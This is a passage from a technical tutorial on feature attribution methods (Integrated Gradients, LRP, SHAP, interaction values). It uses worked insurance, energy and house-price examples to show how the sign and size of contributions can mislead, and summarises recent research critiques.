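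Shapley values and Integrated Gradients differ when a feature enters an interaction nonlinearly. If the last term of the formula becomes 15,000 × smoker² × obese, every customer's prediction stays the same, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, and so do the Shapley values. Integrated Gradients, however, now gives 18,000 for smoking and 5,000 for obesity, because it uses the model's slope at values between 0 and 1, such as 40% smoker, that no customer can have. Two networks can therefore make the same prediction for every possible customer and still get different explanations. Implementation invariance does not rule this out, because the networks are different functions at the values in between.

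Interventional Shapley values can also rest on unrealistic inputs, but for yes-or-no columns this is usually a smaller problem than using fractional values, because a combination such as a non-obese smoker describes an ordinary customer, while no customer has a smoking value of 0.4.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also differ when the model has a kink. Letzgus and colleagues give the example of an auction whose price is the higher of two bids, 1,100 and 900. With bids of zero as the reference, the first bid is higher all along the straight line, so Integrated Gradients gives the first bidder the full 1,100 and the second bidder nothing. The Shapley values are 650 and 450, because without the first bidder the price would still have been 900. They warn more generally that Integrated Gradients may miss part of the model's behaviour because it uses only points on the line between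 the reference and the input.

### Gradient × input and relevance propagation

Gradient × input multiplies each feature's value by its slope at the instance. It takes one backward pass through the network and is equivalent to Integrated Gradients with a zero reference and a single step. For the obese smoker, it gives 23,000 for smoking and 15,000 for obesity. The total of 38,000 exceeds the deviation because each attribution includes the whole interaction.

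Its implicit reference is zero in every column. The meaning of zero depends on how the analyst coded the table. If the column recorded non-smokers as 1 and smokers as 0, every smoker would get a contribution of zero for smoking. If the analyst standardised the columns, zero would mean the average.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the prediction at the output of a network and passes it back, layer by layer, to the inputs. A neuron j that feeds neuron k receives

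(zⱼₖ / sum of all z entering k) × Rₖ

where zⱼₖ is the output of j times the weight of the connection, and Rₖ is the amount that k has received. The total for j is the sum over all the neurons it feeds.

Suppose that a small network computes the insurance cost as

3,000 + 8,000 × smoker + 15,000 × max(0, smoker + obese − 1)

This gives the right cost for all four groups. The max(0, …) part is a ReLU, the most common kind of neuron, and the constants 3,000 and −1 are *biases*. If LRP treats the biases as extra inputs, it gives 23,000 and 15,000, the same as gradient × input. If it leaves them out of the rule, it gives about 17,500 and 8,500, which add up to the whole prediction of 26,000, including the 3,000 in every customer's prediction. LRP is therefore complete only in the version without biases, and only in the sense that its scores sum to the prediction. Higgs and colleagues accordingly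 class LRP and gradient × input as methods with an implicit baseline, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP as methods with an explicit one.

LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, even for networks with thousands of inputs. Its LRP-γ variant gives extra weight to positive connections, which makes the scores less noisy and, according to Letzgus and colleagues, closer to Shapley values in practice.

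Subtracting 1,000 dollars from the output is not enough to move LRP's reference, because it changes only the last bias and leaves the explanation essentially unchanged. Letzgus and colleagues therefore either retrain a second network on the shifted predictions or rewrite the last two layers so that the shift affects the hidden neurons. DeepLIFT, a related method, takes an explicit reference and propagates differences from it backward through the network. On the small insurance network with the healthy reference, its standard rule gives attributions of 15,500 and 7,500.

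### Models that are additive by construction

Some models need no attribution method. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each coefficient × value term of a linear model with a curve:

prediction = constant + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The contribution of feature i is the height of its curve at the instance minus the curve's average over the background data. Break-down in any order and interventional Shapley values both give this amount, so the analyst only has to choose the reference and the output scale.

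An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves from boosted trees, each using one or two features. The two-feature trees add selected interactions as separate terms. With the four equally common groups, an EBM could represent the insurance formula as 10,750 plus 7,750 for smoking, 3,750 for obesity and 3,750 for their interaction. An explanation can list the interaction separately or split it equally between the two features, which gives the Shapley values of 9,625 for smoking and 5,625 for obesity.

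The loss in accuracy from leaving out the pair term depends on how strongly the features interact. Without that term, the best additive fit to the insurance formula is wrong by 3,750 for every group, and it predicts a cost of −750 for the healthy group. If the features did not interact in the true costs, leaving out the term would not reduce accuracy.

Experiments support this. Gosiewska and Biecek's one-split boosted trees are GAMs. Among the 28 datasets, they single out one, an artificial logic problem, where the models' performance differed significantly and adding interactions improved it. Linear models can lose more accuracy because they also miss curved relationships. Lundberg and colleagues found that boosted trees predicted better than linear models on all three of their medical datasets. In a simulation, a linear model was more accurate until the true relationship became sufficiently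 curved. As the curvature grew, it also put more weight on features that had no effect on the outcome, so its contributions were easy to read but misleading about the data. An analyst can measure the loss of accuracy on a particular table by training both kinds of model and comparing their errors on held-out rows.

### The methods compared

| Method | Models | Reference | Completeness | Randomness |
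|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Any | Background data | Yes, forced by the fit | Sampled subsets |
| TreeSHAP, interventional | Trees | Background data | Yes | None once the rows are fixed |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | Trees | Training rows, through node counts | Yes | None |
| LIME | Any | Implicit, from the altered rows | No | Altered rows |
| Break-down | Any | Background data | Yes | None once the order and rows are fixed |
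| Tree path (Saabas) | Trees | Average at the root | Yes | None |
| Integrated Gradients | Differentiable, mainly neural networks | A chosen input, or an average over several | Yes, apart from step error | None for a single reference |
| Gradient × input | Differentiable | Implicit zero | For linear models and ReLU networks without biases | None |
| LRP | Mainly neural networks | Implicit zero | Sums to the whole prediction if the rule omits biases | None |
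| Reading off the terms | Linear models, GAMs, EBMs | Background data | Yes | None |

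## Reading the sign of a contribution

With any of these methods, a plus sign means only that the feature's value moved the prediction up, given the reference and the method. Shapley values average the change in the prediction over all orders of adding features, while break-down uses a single order. Default LIME compares altered rows inside the instance's bin with those outside it.

People often read more into the sign than that. Suppose a model predicts a building's daily energy use in kilowatt-hours from the outdoor temperature in degrees Celsius:

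energy = 10 + 0.1 × (temperature − 18)²

The building uses the least energy at 18 degrees, since it needs heating on colder days and cooling on warmer ones. Suppose the model's only feature is temperature, and its average prediction over the background days is 13 kWh. For a day at 8 degrees it predicts 20 kWh, so temperature contributes +7 kWh. This means that a temperature of 8 degrees puts the predicted use 7 kWh above the average for the background days.

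### "More of the feature raises the prediction"

It is tempting to conclude from the +7 that a warmer day would need more energy. In fact it would need less. The slope of the formula is 0.2 × (temperature − 18), which is −2 at 8 degrees. Any combination of signs can occur:

| Temperature | Prediction | Contribution | Slope per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | +7 | −2 |
| 16 | 10.4 | −2.6 | −0.4 |
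| 20 | 10.4 | −2.6 | +0.4 |
| 28 | 20 | +7 | +2 |

If the background days lie symmetrically around 18 degrees, each cold day has a warm counterpart with the same contribution and the opposite slope. The sign of the contribution therefore matches the sign of the slope on only half of the days, so for this model, inferring the direction from the sign is no more accurate than guessing at random.

### "Zero means the feature does not matter"

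At 12.5 degrees the model predicts almost exactly the average of 13 kWh, so temperature contributes practically nothing. This only means that the day's temperature leaves the prediction near the average. Temperature is still the only feature the model uses, and one more degree would lower the prediction by 1 kWh.

A zero can also come from averaging, when positive and negative contributions cancel, as they did for the hour of the day in the bicycle example. The reverse inference is safer, because a feature that the model never uses gets an interventional Shapley contribution of zero.

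### "The sign is a property of the feature"

Temperature contributes +7 at 8 degrees, −3 at 18 and +7 at 28, with the same model and background days. The sign therefore applies only to the temperature value in one row, and it is wrong to report the +7 as "temperature has a positive effect on energy use". A different reference can also change the sign, as can correlated features under the conditional treatment.

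Some features have no overall direction. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove that a feature can have a large average absolute SHAP value while the best straight-line fit to the model's predictions gives it a coefficient of zero. Their example is the square of a feature whose values are symmetric around zero, which has the same shape as the energy formula. They propose listing the average absolute SHAP value next to the coefficient from a linear fit and a score for how well that fit reproduces the predictions. For the energy model with symmetric background days, the coefficient and the score would both be zero. Without the score, a reader could take the zero coefficient to mean that temperature has no effect.

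Even the same value of a feature can contribute positively to one prediction and negatively to another. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that scores patients for heart disease. It plots the SHAP value of age for a patient and the 50 most similar patients. Some neighbours of the same or nearly the same age have positive values and others negative ones, so one patient's sign would be a poor guide to how the model treats people of that age.

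A dependence plot, which plots many SHAP values against a feature, reveals this kind of instability but can suggest a false direction. Günther and colleagues describe a 43-year-old whose age has a SHAP value of −0.22, while the value for a 53-year-old is about zero. A doctor could easily conclude that the younger patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. In another of their examples, the SHAP values rise with age across similar patients, but the model's prediction for one patient falls when only that patient's age increases.

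The contribution of age can rise with age while the prediction falls, because a change in age can alter every feature's contribution. Suppose ten more years raise the contribution of age by 0.2, lower the contribution of chest pain during exercise by 0.3, and leave the others unchanged. The prediction then falls by 0.1, but the plot for age shows only the rise. In an additive model, each contribution depends only on its own feature, so the plot shows how the prediction changes with that feature.

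Günther and colleagues test whether such a plot is reliable near a given patient by varying age for every patient in the neighbourhood and recording how much each prediction changes. They draw the largest and smallest changes as an envelope around the trend in the SHAP values. The plot is a fair guide to direction for all these patients if the envelope is narrow, but it does not show how predictions respond to age if the envelope is wide.

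They also prove that if, within the neighbourhood, the variance left in each feature's SHAP value once the feature's own value is known is at most ε on average, an additive model can reproduce the predictions there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. With ten features the bound is 100ε, so it is of little use unless ε is very small. The envelope is more useful in practice because it measures the changes directly.

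### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem seen in the energy formula is general. The theorem covers methods that are complete, in the usual sense, and linear, meaning that they explain a sum of one-feature functions by explaining each function separately. In any additive model, these two properties force each feature's contribution to equal the height of its curve at the instance minus the curve's average over the background data, as for the GAMs above. The paper's main examples are SHAP and Integrated Gradients. LIME is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it.

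The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models, and neural networks easily meet this requirement. Essentially, a model's behaviour in the region near the instance must not determine its behaviour elsewhere, and some of the background data must lie outside that region.

Suppose a reader sees only the contributions and uses any rule, possibly a random one, to decide whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the prediction. Consider the probability that the rule answers "raise" when that is correct and the probability that it answers "lower" when that is correct, each for the model on which the rule does worst. By the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves with one half for each.

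The argument works by constructing two models with the same contributions and opposite slopes. Let model A be the energy formula. Model B also predicts 20 at 8 degrees, but between 7 and 9 degrees its prediction rises by 2 for each degree, and at every other temperature it predicts 12. Suppose one in eight background days falls between 7 and 9 degrees, with an average of 8. Model B's average prediction is then

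1/8 × 20 + 7/8 × 12 = 13

which is also model A's average. Temperature contributes +7 in both models, but the slope is −2 in A and +2 in B. A rule that sees only the +7 has to treat the two alike. If it answers "raise" with probability p, it is right with probability p for B and 1 − p for A, and these add up to 1. With more features, the same construction works on each curve of an additive model.

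The same argument applies beyond questions about slopes. Bilodeau and colleagues apply it to other uses of attributions, including algorithmic recourse (advising people on what to change to get a better outcome) and the search for spurious features, which a model should not be relying on. They conclude that once someone has defined the task concretely, evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform many complex attribution methods.

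### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem shows that a reader's rule can fail in the worst case, but short summaries tend to overstate this as "fails". Model B is a strange model that few training procedures would produce from real energy data, and the rule could still be right for most models that people train. However, the contributions cannot show whether the model at hand is one of the exceptions.

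The contributions are still correct. Both models predict 7 kWh more for the 8-degree day than for the average background day, and the +7 is that difference.

The theorem does not apply to linear models because their slope is the same everywhere. Each contribution is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its reference value, so a reader who knows whether the value is above or below the reference can work out the sign of the slope. For example, a positive contribution from a value below the reference means a negative slope. With a single reference row, this also works for an additive model if the feature's curve only rises or only falls.

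An example in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) shows why it matters which side of the average a value is on. A model predicts x₁ − x₂², and a person has x₂ = 4. The Shapley value of x₂ is −3 if x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, and +12 if it is spread evenly between 2 and 8. The slope at x₂ = 4 is −8 in both cases, so someone who wants to change their score cannot rely on the sign alone. But 4 is above the first population's average of 3.5 and below the second's average of 5. Someone who knew this as well as the sign would infer the right direction both times, because −x₂² falls throughout both ranges.

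For curved models, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show how far this reasoning can be off. They consider methods that are complete for a single reference, linear, and give zero to any feature that never changes the output. For a smooth model, every such method gives

contribution = slope × (value − reference value) + remainder

The energy model at 8 degrees, where the slope is −2, shows when the remainder matters:

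| Reference day | Prediction for that day | Slope × distance | Remainder | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 degrees | 11.6 | +12 | −3.6 | +8.4 |
| 30 degrees | 24.4 | +44 | −48.4 | −4.4 |

With the 14-degree day as the reference, the contribution is positive and the value is below the reference, which correctly implies a negative slope. The same reasoning gives the wrong direction with the 30-degree day, because the remainder outweighs the first term. A nearby reference is therefore safer for inferring the direction of the slope.

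Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the size of the remainder for features scaled to run from 0 to 1. The bound grows with the number of features, the model's maximum curvature, and how sensitive the method's contributions are to small changes in the model. It is zero for a linear model. They extend the idea to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks, but the bound is not useful for tree ensembles, because their predictions change in jumps.

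Comparing a house with one other house also lets a reader check signs against common sense. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) does this for a house-price model, using attributions normalised for pairs of houses. The attribution should be positive for floor area and building grade, negative for traffic noise, and zero when the two houses have the same value. Explanations based on such pairs met these expectations more often than the alternatives. That makes them easier to accept, but it is weaker evidence that they are correct, because an accurate explanation will fail the check if the model has wrongly learned that noise raises prices.

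### Later results on complex models

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation reveals anything about the model beyond the prediction itself, which is a broader question than Bilodeau and colleagues ask. They start with all the models that would give the same prediction, then keep only those that would also give the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less able to fit random labels than the starting set.

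By this standard, interventional SHAP values are uninformative if we know only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. The contributions depend only on the average prediction and on the model's output at points that share at least one feature value with the instance. A deep enough tree can fit any sample of other points using tiny leaves that exclude all the points sharing a value with the instance, so knowing the contributions barely restricts how the tree can fit that sample.

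The same holds for generalised additive models whose curves are deep trees. This is more surprising, because SHAP recovers the exact height of each curve at the instance's own value. But these curves can jump anywhere, so they can have any height at the next value.

SHAP values are informative for a single tree whose depth has a known limit, but a sum of several hundred shallow trees can be equivalent to one very deep tree. "Informative" also means only that the values narrow down what the model could be to some extent, so a plus sign does not guarantee a positive slope. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple or stable the model is, or supply explanations that hold for a whole region around the instance.

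*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar name but is about ranking features, not the signs of their contributions. It builds on the fact that when features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them differently. For example, the three regressions with near-duplicate area columns made almost the same predictions with very different contributions.

### Finding the direction by querying the model

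A reader who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed can ask the model directly:

1. Choose a range of values for the feature that could plausibly occur together with the row's other values.
2. Make copies of the row, perhaps 20, that differ only in this feature and cover the range evenly.
3. Run the model on the copies and plot the predictions against the feature. This is the row's individual curve, also known as an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve.
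4. Choose a step h that is large enough to matter in practice, and calculate the slope at the row's own value as [prediction at (value + h) − prediction at (value − h)] / 2h.
5. Compare the slope with the sign of the contribution.

This takes about two dozen model evaluations per feature, far fewer than KernelSHAP usually needs for one explanation. For the 8-degree day and a step of one degree, the model predicts 22.1 at 7 degrees and 18.1 at 9 degrees, so the slope is (18.1 − 22.1)/2 = −2.

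The curve is worth drawing even when the slope seems sufficient. Here the curve falls until 18 degrees and then rises, reaching 20 again at 28 degrees. A small increase from 8 degrees therefore lowers the predicted energy, but an increase of more than 20 degrees would raise it.

The step size matters most for tree models, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. Günther and colleagues use this zero slope as an example of an explanation that is correct but uninformative. Suppose a tree predicts 395,000 for houses between 100 and 125 m² and 430,000 for larger ones. For a house of 120 m², a step of 1 m² in each direction gives a slope of zero. A step of 10 m² in each direction crosses the split and gives 35,000/20 = 1,750 per square metre. It makes sense to try several step sizes and state which one produced the slope.

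If the feature is closely tied to others, changing it alone can produce unrealistic rows, such as a house with twice the floor area but the same small rooms. The analyst can use a narrower range or change the related features together. Either way, the curve describes the model's predictions, and reading it as the effect of a real change requires the same causal assumptions as before.

When the slope and the contribution have opposite signs, as on the 8-degree day, both are correct. The cold explains why the prediction is above average, so the contribution is the right number for explaining an unusually high forecast, while the curve shows how the prediction would change on a milder day.

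## Reading the size of a contribution

A contribution has the same unit as the model's output. On the 8-degree day, temperature contributed 7 kWh, and the area of the example house contributed 40,000 to its predicted price. If a model predicts the logarithm of a price, its contributions are differences between logarithms. Readers who know regression can easily mistake a contribution for a coefficient or an effect size. To judge whether it is large, they also need something to compare it with, which attribution methods don't provide.

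### Contribution, coefficient and effect size

Suppose the areas of houses in the town have a standard deviation of 30 m², their ages have a standard deviation of 13 years, and area and age are uncorrelated. The house formula's predictions then have a standard deviation of √(60,000² + 13,000²), or about 61,400.

| Quantity | Area | Age | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | +40,000 | −10,000 | This house with the average house |
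| Coefficient | 2,000 per m² | −1,000 per year | Two houses one unit apart |
| Standardised coefficient | 0.98 | −0.21 | Two houses one standard deviation apart, in standard deviations of the prediction |

The size of a coefficient depends on the feature's unit. Measuring age in decades would multiply its coefficient by ten but leave its contribution at −10,000. Standardising removes this dependence, but a standardised coefficient describes the whole dataset, while a contribution describes one row. For a house of 101 m² that is 35 years old, area contributes +2,000 and age −15,000, although area has by far the larger standardised coefficient.

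Cohen's d, a common effect size, is the difference between the means of two groups divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If detached houses sell for 420,000 on average and terraced ones for 372,000, with a standard deviation of 60,000 in each group, d is 0.8, which is large by Cohen's convention. Dividing area's contribution by the standard deviation of the predictions gives a similar-looking number, 0.65. But this compares a single house with the average rather than two groups, so Cohen's labels of small, medium and large do not apply.

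A contribution's size also doesn't measure how sensitive the prediction is to the feature near this row. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of this sensitivity in *VARSHAP*. They vary the features slightly around the instance and record how much the variance of the predictions falls when one feature stays fixed, averaged over subsets as in a Shapley value. For a linear model whose features are varied independently, the reduction is the feature's squared coefficient times its variance. If area varies by 3 m² and age by 1.3 years, the reduction is 6,000² for area and 1,300² for age, for every house in the town. A house of average size would still get 6,000² for area, although area's Shapley contribution would be zero. However, the measure is in squared units of money and cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

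### Three yardsticks

The most common yardstick is the standard deviation of the model's predictions. Area's +40,000 is about 0.65 standard deviations, and age's −10,000 is about 0.16. These figures compare the contributions with the differences the model usually predicts between houses, but do not show whether the amounts matter to anyone. If a model predicted nearly the same price for every house, even a contribution of 500 could be a whole standard deviation.

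A contribution can also be compared with the model's typical error on held-out data. If predictions typically miss the sale price by 35,000, a buyer and seller who argue over the 10,000 for age are arguing over much less than the model's usual error. The contribution itself is not uncertain by 35,000, because the formula gives exactly −10,000. A contribution larger than the error isn't necessarily meaningful. In the earlier regression with two near-duplicate area columns, one column contributed +100,000 and the other −60,000, and neither number meant much on its own.

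A threshold from the domain connects size to a decision. Suppose an insurer reviews every application with a predicted yearly cost above 10,000, and the model is the earlier formula:

cost = 3,000 + 8,000 × smoker + 15,000 × smoker × obese

Subtracting a feature's contribution from the prediction gives the prediction without that feature only when the feature does not interact with others. The prediction for an obese smoker is 26,000, and smoking contributes 15,500 when the reference is a healthy person. The remaining 10,500 is high enough to require a review, but the model predicts only 3,000 for an obese non-smoker. To find out whether the application would need a review if the applicant did not smoke, the analyst should run the model on the changed row. Whether a contribution moves a prediction across the threshold is also a poor measure of the feature's general importance, since a contribution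 of 500 can decide a case near the threshold, while one of 10,000 may not change the decision when the prediction is far above it.

Another habit is to express a contribution as a percentage of the prediction or the deviation, but such shares depend heavily on the constant.

### Interactions behind a single number

In the insurance formula, obesity contributes 7,500 to the obese smoker's prediction. A different model could predict

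cost = 3,000 + 15,500 × smoker + 7,500 × obese

For the obese smoker, this model gives the same prediction as the other model and, with the same reference, the same two contributions. For an obese non-smoker, it predicts 10,500 instead of 3,000. Obesity's contribution of 7,500 is therefore an effect of obesity alone in this model, but half of its interaction with smoking in the other.

A feature's effect on the prediction can depend on which features are already known, and any Shapley explanation hides these differences by averaging over orders. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* gives the example of a model that predicts a health-care worker's disease risk. Learning of a fever before the result of a swab test raises the predicted risk by 0.10, but learning of it after a positive test raises it by only 0.03, because the prediction is already close to 1.

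*SHAP interaction values* separate the two parts. For features i and j and a subset S of the other features, the interaction is

δ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

This is how much more i changes the output when j is present than when j is absent. The interaction value averages δ(S) over the subsets with Shapley weights and gives half of the result to each feature:

φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 (M − 1)!) ] × δ(S)

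A feature's *main effect*, φᵢᵢ, is its contribution minus all of its interaction values. In the insurance formula with the healthy reference, δ is 26,000 − 11,000 − 3,000 + 3,000 = 15,000.

| | With smoking | With obesity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 8,000 (main effect) | 7,500 | 15,500 |
| Obesity | 7,500 | 0 (main effect) | 7,500 |

The second model would have main effects of 15,500 and 7,500 and no interaction. The split between main effect and interaction also depends on the reference. When the reference is the four equally common groups, obesity's main effect is 3,750 instead of zero, because half of the people in those groups smoke.

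For a tree ensemble, software can compute these values exactly, but a model with ten features has 45 pairs to check. An interaction value also doesn't show how the two features combine. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives an example in which two models have the same interaction, −0.25, for different reasons. Both models use two features spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first outputs 1 if either feature exceeds 0.5, and the instance has two high values, so each feature makes the other unnecessary. The second outputs 1 only if both exceed 0.5, and the instance has one high and one low value, so the low value stops the high one from having any effect.

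### Standalone and in-context effects

Oh proposes a method that tells such cases apart. For each background row, it runs the model on four rows: the instance, the background row, the background row with one feature taken from the instance, and the instance with that feature taken from the background row. The averages over background rows give four effects:

- The *standalone effect* is the change from putting the instance's value into the background row.
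- The *in-context effect* is the change from putting it back into the instance after replacing it with the background value.
- The *remaining-feature effect* is the change from giving the background row all of the instance's other values.
- The *interaction effect* is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect.

For the obese smoker compared with the healthy reference, smoking has a standalone effect of 8,000, an in-context effect of 23,000 and an interaction effect of 15,000. Obesity has a standalone effect of zero, and its in-context and interaction effects are both 15,000. With two features, the Shapley contribution is the midpoint of the standalone and in-context effects. Like gradient × input, the in-context effects count the interaction twice, so they do not satisfy completeness.

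Oh then gives each feature one of six labels. An effect counts as relevant if it exceeds 0.1 standard deviations of the model's output over the background rows. For the house formula, that threshold would be about 6,100. Each feature gets the label from the first rule it matches in this table.

| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Neither the standalone nor the in-context effect is relevant | A column the model ignores |
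| Standalone | The interaction effect is below the threshold, or below a tenth of the larger of the standalone and in-context effects | Area in the house formula |
| Reversed | Both effects are relevant and have opposite signs | x₁ in 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂ when both values are high |
| Amplified | The in-context effect is larger than the standalone effect | Smoking, for an obese person |
| Redundant | The in-context effect is smaller, and the other features alone reproduce at least half of the lost effect | Either feature when one high value is enough and both are high |
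| Gated | The in-context effect is smaller, and the other features do not replace the lost effect | Obesity, for a non-smoker |

The method repeats the labelling on 300 resamples of the background rows and reports the most frequent label and how often it occurred. Oh tested this on synthetic functions and found that labels from trained models matched labels from the true function 95% of the time at a threshold of 0.1, about 97% at 0.2, but only 60 to 70% at 0.01. Part of the gain at higher thresholds is probably automatic, because more features are then labelled inactive in both sets. The threshold is therefore a judgement about which effects are worth mentioning, and Oh reports it with every explanation.

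To find out whether the labels add anything to SHAP values, Oh explained 60 predictions from each of four random forests, trained on insurance charges, wine quality, Californian house prices and bicycle rentals. Oh kept only the entries with a confident label other than "inactive" (812 of 3,360) and compared pairs from the same dataset whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. There were 3,993 such pairs. The labels differed in 45% of the insurance pairs, 51% of the wine and bicycle pairs, and 57% of the housing pairs. In two wines, for example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but its effect was labelled standalone in one and amplified in the other.

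For comparison, the most common label covered 47% of the entries, so two entries picked at random from the four datasets combined would differ at least 55% of the time. Knowing that two SHAP values match therefore gives little information about whether the features act in the same way. A classifier that had only the SHAP value guessed the label correctly 37% of the time, which is worse than always guessing the most common one. When it also had the main effect and the total interaction, it was right 76% of the time. Computing SHAP interaction values therefore provides much of the missing information.

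### Smoking in an insurance model

Oh's insurance example is similar to the formula above but uses real data. A random forest predicted medical charges with an R² of 0.864 on test data. For the smokers among 50 people, the standalone effect of smoking averaged about 18,800 dollars. The interaction effect averaged +7,198 dollars for obese smokers, those with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, and −8,804 dollars for other smokers. Adding these to the standalone effect gives in-context effects of roughly 26,000 and 10,000 dollars, so smoking raised the prediction about two and a half times as much for obese smokers as for other smokers. The average for obese smokers comes from only seven people.

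As a check, Oh switched each person's smoking status and recorded how the prediction changed. These changes had a correlation of 0.96 with the in-context effects. This is evidence that the in-context effects describe the model, although the check is close to how those effects are defined.

An R² of 0.864 means the typical error is about 37% of the standard deviation of the charges. Oh's threshold of 0.1 standard deviations is about a quarter of that error, so a feature can count as relevant even if its effect on the prediction is small compared with the model's typical error.

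Oh lists several limits. Explaining all features took 1.4 to 15 times as long as SHAP's permutation explainer. The effects are estimated from sampled background rows. With 100 rows, random variation in the interaction effect is about 8% of the in-context effect. The method is slightly less precise at finding interacting pairs than the best interaction indices, and it identified reversed effects less reliably than most others. It also combines all the other features into one context, so the label "gated" does not identify the feature responsible. For strongly correlated features, Oh recommends reporting both interventional and conditional results. No user study has tested whether the labels help people.

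The size of a contribution also depends on how it is defined. An earlier version of the work reported a standalone effect of almost zero for smoking. Oh attributes this to a rule that counted a standalone effect only when the feature alone matched the full model's accuracy.

### Large average size without a direction

Analysts often rank features by the average absolute size of their contributions over many rows. This average has the same unit as the contributions but drops their signs. Kim and colleagues therefore propose the φ-table, which also includes the coefficients from a straight-line fit, each with a confidence interval, and the R² of the fit, which they call fidelity.

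In a synthetic test with known effects, the coefficients had the correct sign for both features with a linear effect in all 100 repetitions. But about 56% of the features with the largest average contributions had no clear direction, and the rankings by contribution and by coefficient had a correlation of only 0.46. Kim and colleagues then trained random forests on seven real datasets and counted a direction as unclear if the confidence interval included zero.

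| Dataset | Top features without a clear direction | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 36% | 0.40 |
| Air quality | 19% | 0.96 |
| Californian house prices | 12% | 0.80 |
| Energy efficiency of buildings | 12% | 0.93 |
| Strength of concrete | 2% | 0.61 |
| Aerofoil noise | 0% | 0.64 |
| Power plant output | 0% | 0.98 |

A feature can have a clearly positive or negative coefficient even when its effect on the prediction is curved. In the aerofoil data, every top feature had a clear direction, but the straight-line fit failed to explain more than a third of the variation in the predictions. In the energy formula, if most of the background days were cold, temperature would get a clearly negative coefficient, although warming raises the predicted energy use on hot days.

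High fidelity does not guarantee stable coefficients either. Kim and colleagues refitted the coefficients on resampled rows and scored their stability from 0 to 1. The Californian data scored 0.64, while the other datasets scored between 0.89 and 0.99. Correlation between features may be one cause. Kim and colleagues prove that when two features have a correlation of ρ, a small error in the data can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ) in the coefficients, or 100 when ρ is 0.99, even if the fit is perfect.

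### The charge that size does not track relevance

Since 2023, a group of researchers in formal logic has argued that Shapley contributions can mislead readers about which features matter at all. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) summarises the case, and Marques-Silva presented it again in a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

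A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing those features at the instance's values keeps the prediction within a chosen tolerance δ of its original value, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

A regression tree with two yes-or-no features predicts 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it predicts −0.5 if x₂ = 0 and 1.5 if x₂ = 1. For the instance with both features equal to 1, fixing x₁ is enough to guarantee the prediction of 1, so x₁ is the only relevant feature. But if all four combinations are equally common, the Shapley contribution is 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

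Comparing the instance with each background row separately shows where these numbers come from.

| Background row | Prediction for that row | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0 | +0.25 |

The zero for x₁ again results from positive and negative contributions cancelling. The 0.25 for x₂ comes entirely from the first row, where x₁ is 0 and the model uses x₂. "Irrelevant" in this sense therefore means that the feature cannot change the prediction for this instance while x₁ keeps its value, even though the model may use the feature elsewhere.

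The earliest counterexamples were classifiers. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extended the argument to models with real-valued outputs, including continuous ones whose predictions cannot change faster than a fixed rate. The problem therefore also occurs in models whose predictions don't jump as those of trees do.

It also appears in published models, such as the decision tree for diagnosing meningitis that Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examined in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. In 151 of the 768 possible cases (about 20%), at least one irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one. In one case, the patient's age and home area were enough to guarantee the diagnosis. The absence of petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin, was irrelevant but had a Shapley value of −0.14, compared with 0.04 for home area. The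 value is negative because patients without these spots are less likely to get the diagnosis from this tree, but the feature is irrelevant here because the tree gives this patient the diagnosis with or without them.

### A proposed replacement and the defence of Shapley values

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, attribute the failures to the function v rather than to the Shapley formula itself. In SHAP, v gives the model's average output for each subset of features. In their main replacement, v is 1 if the subset is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the regression tree, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

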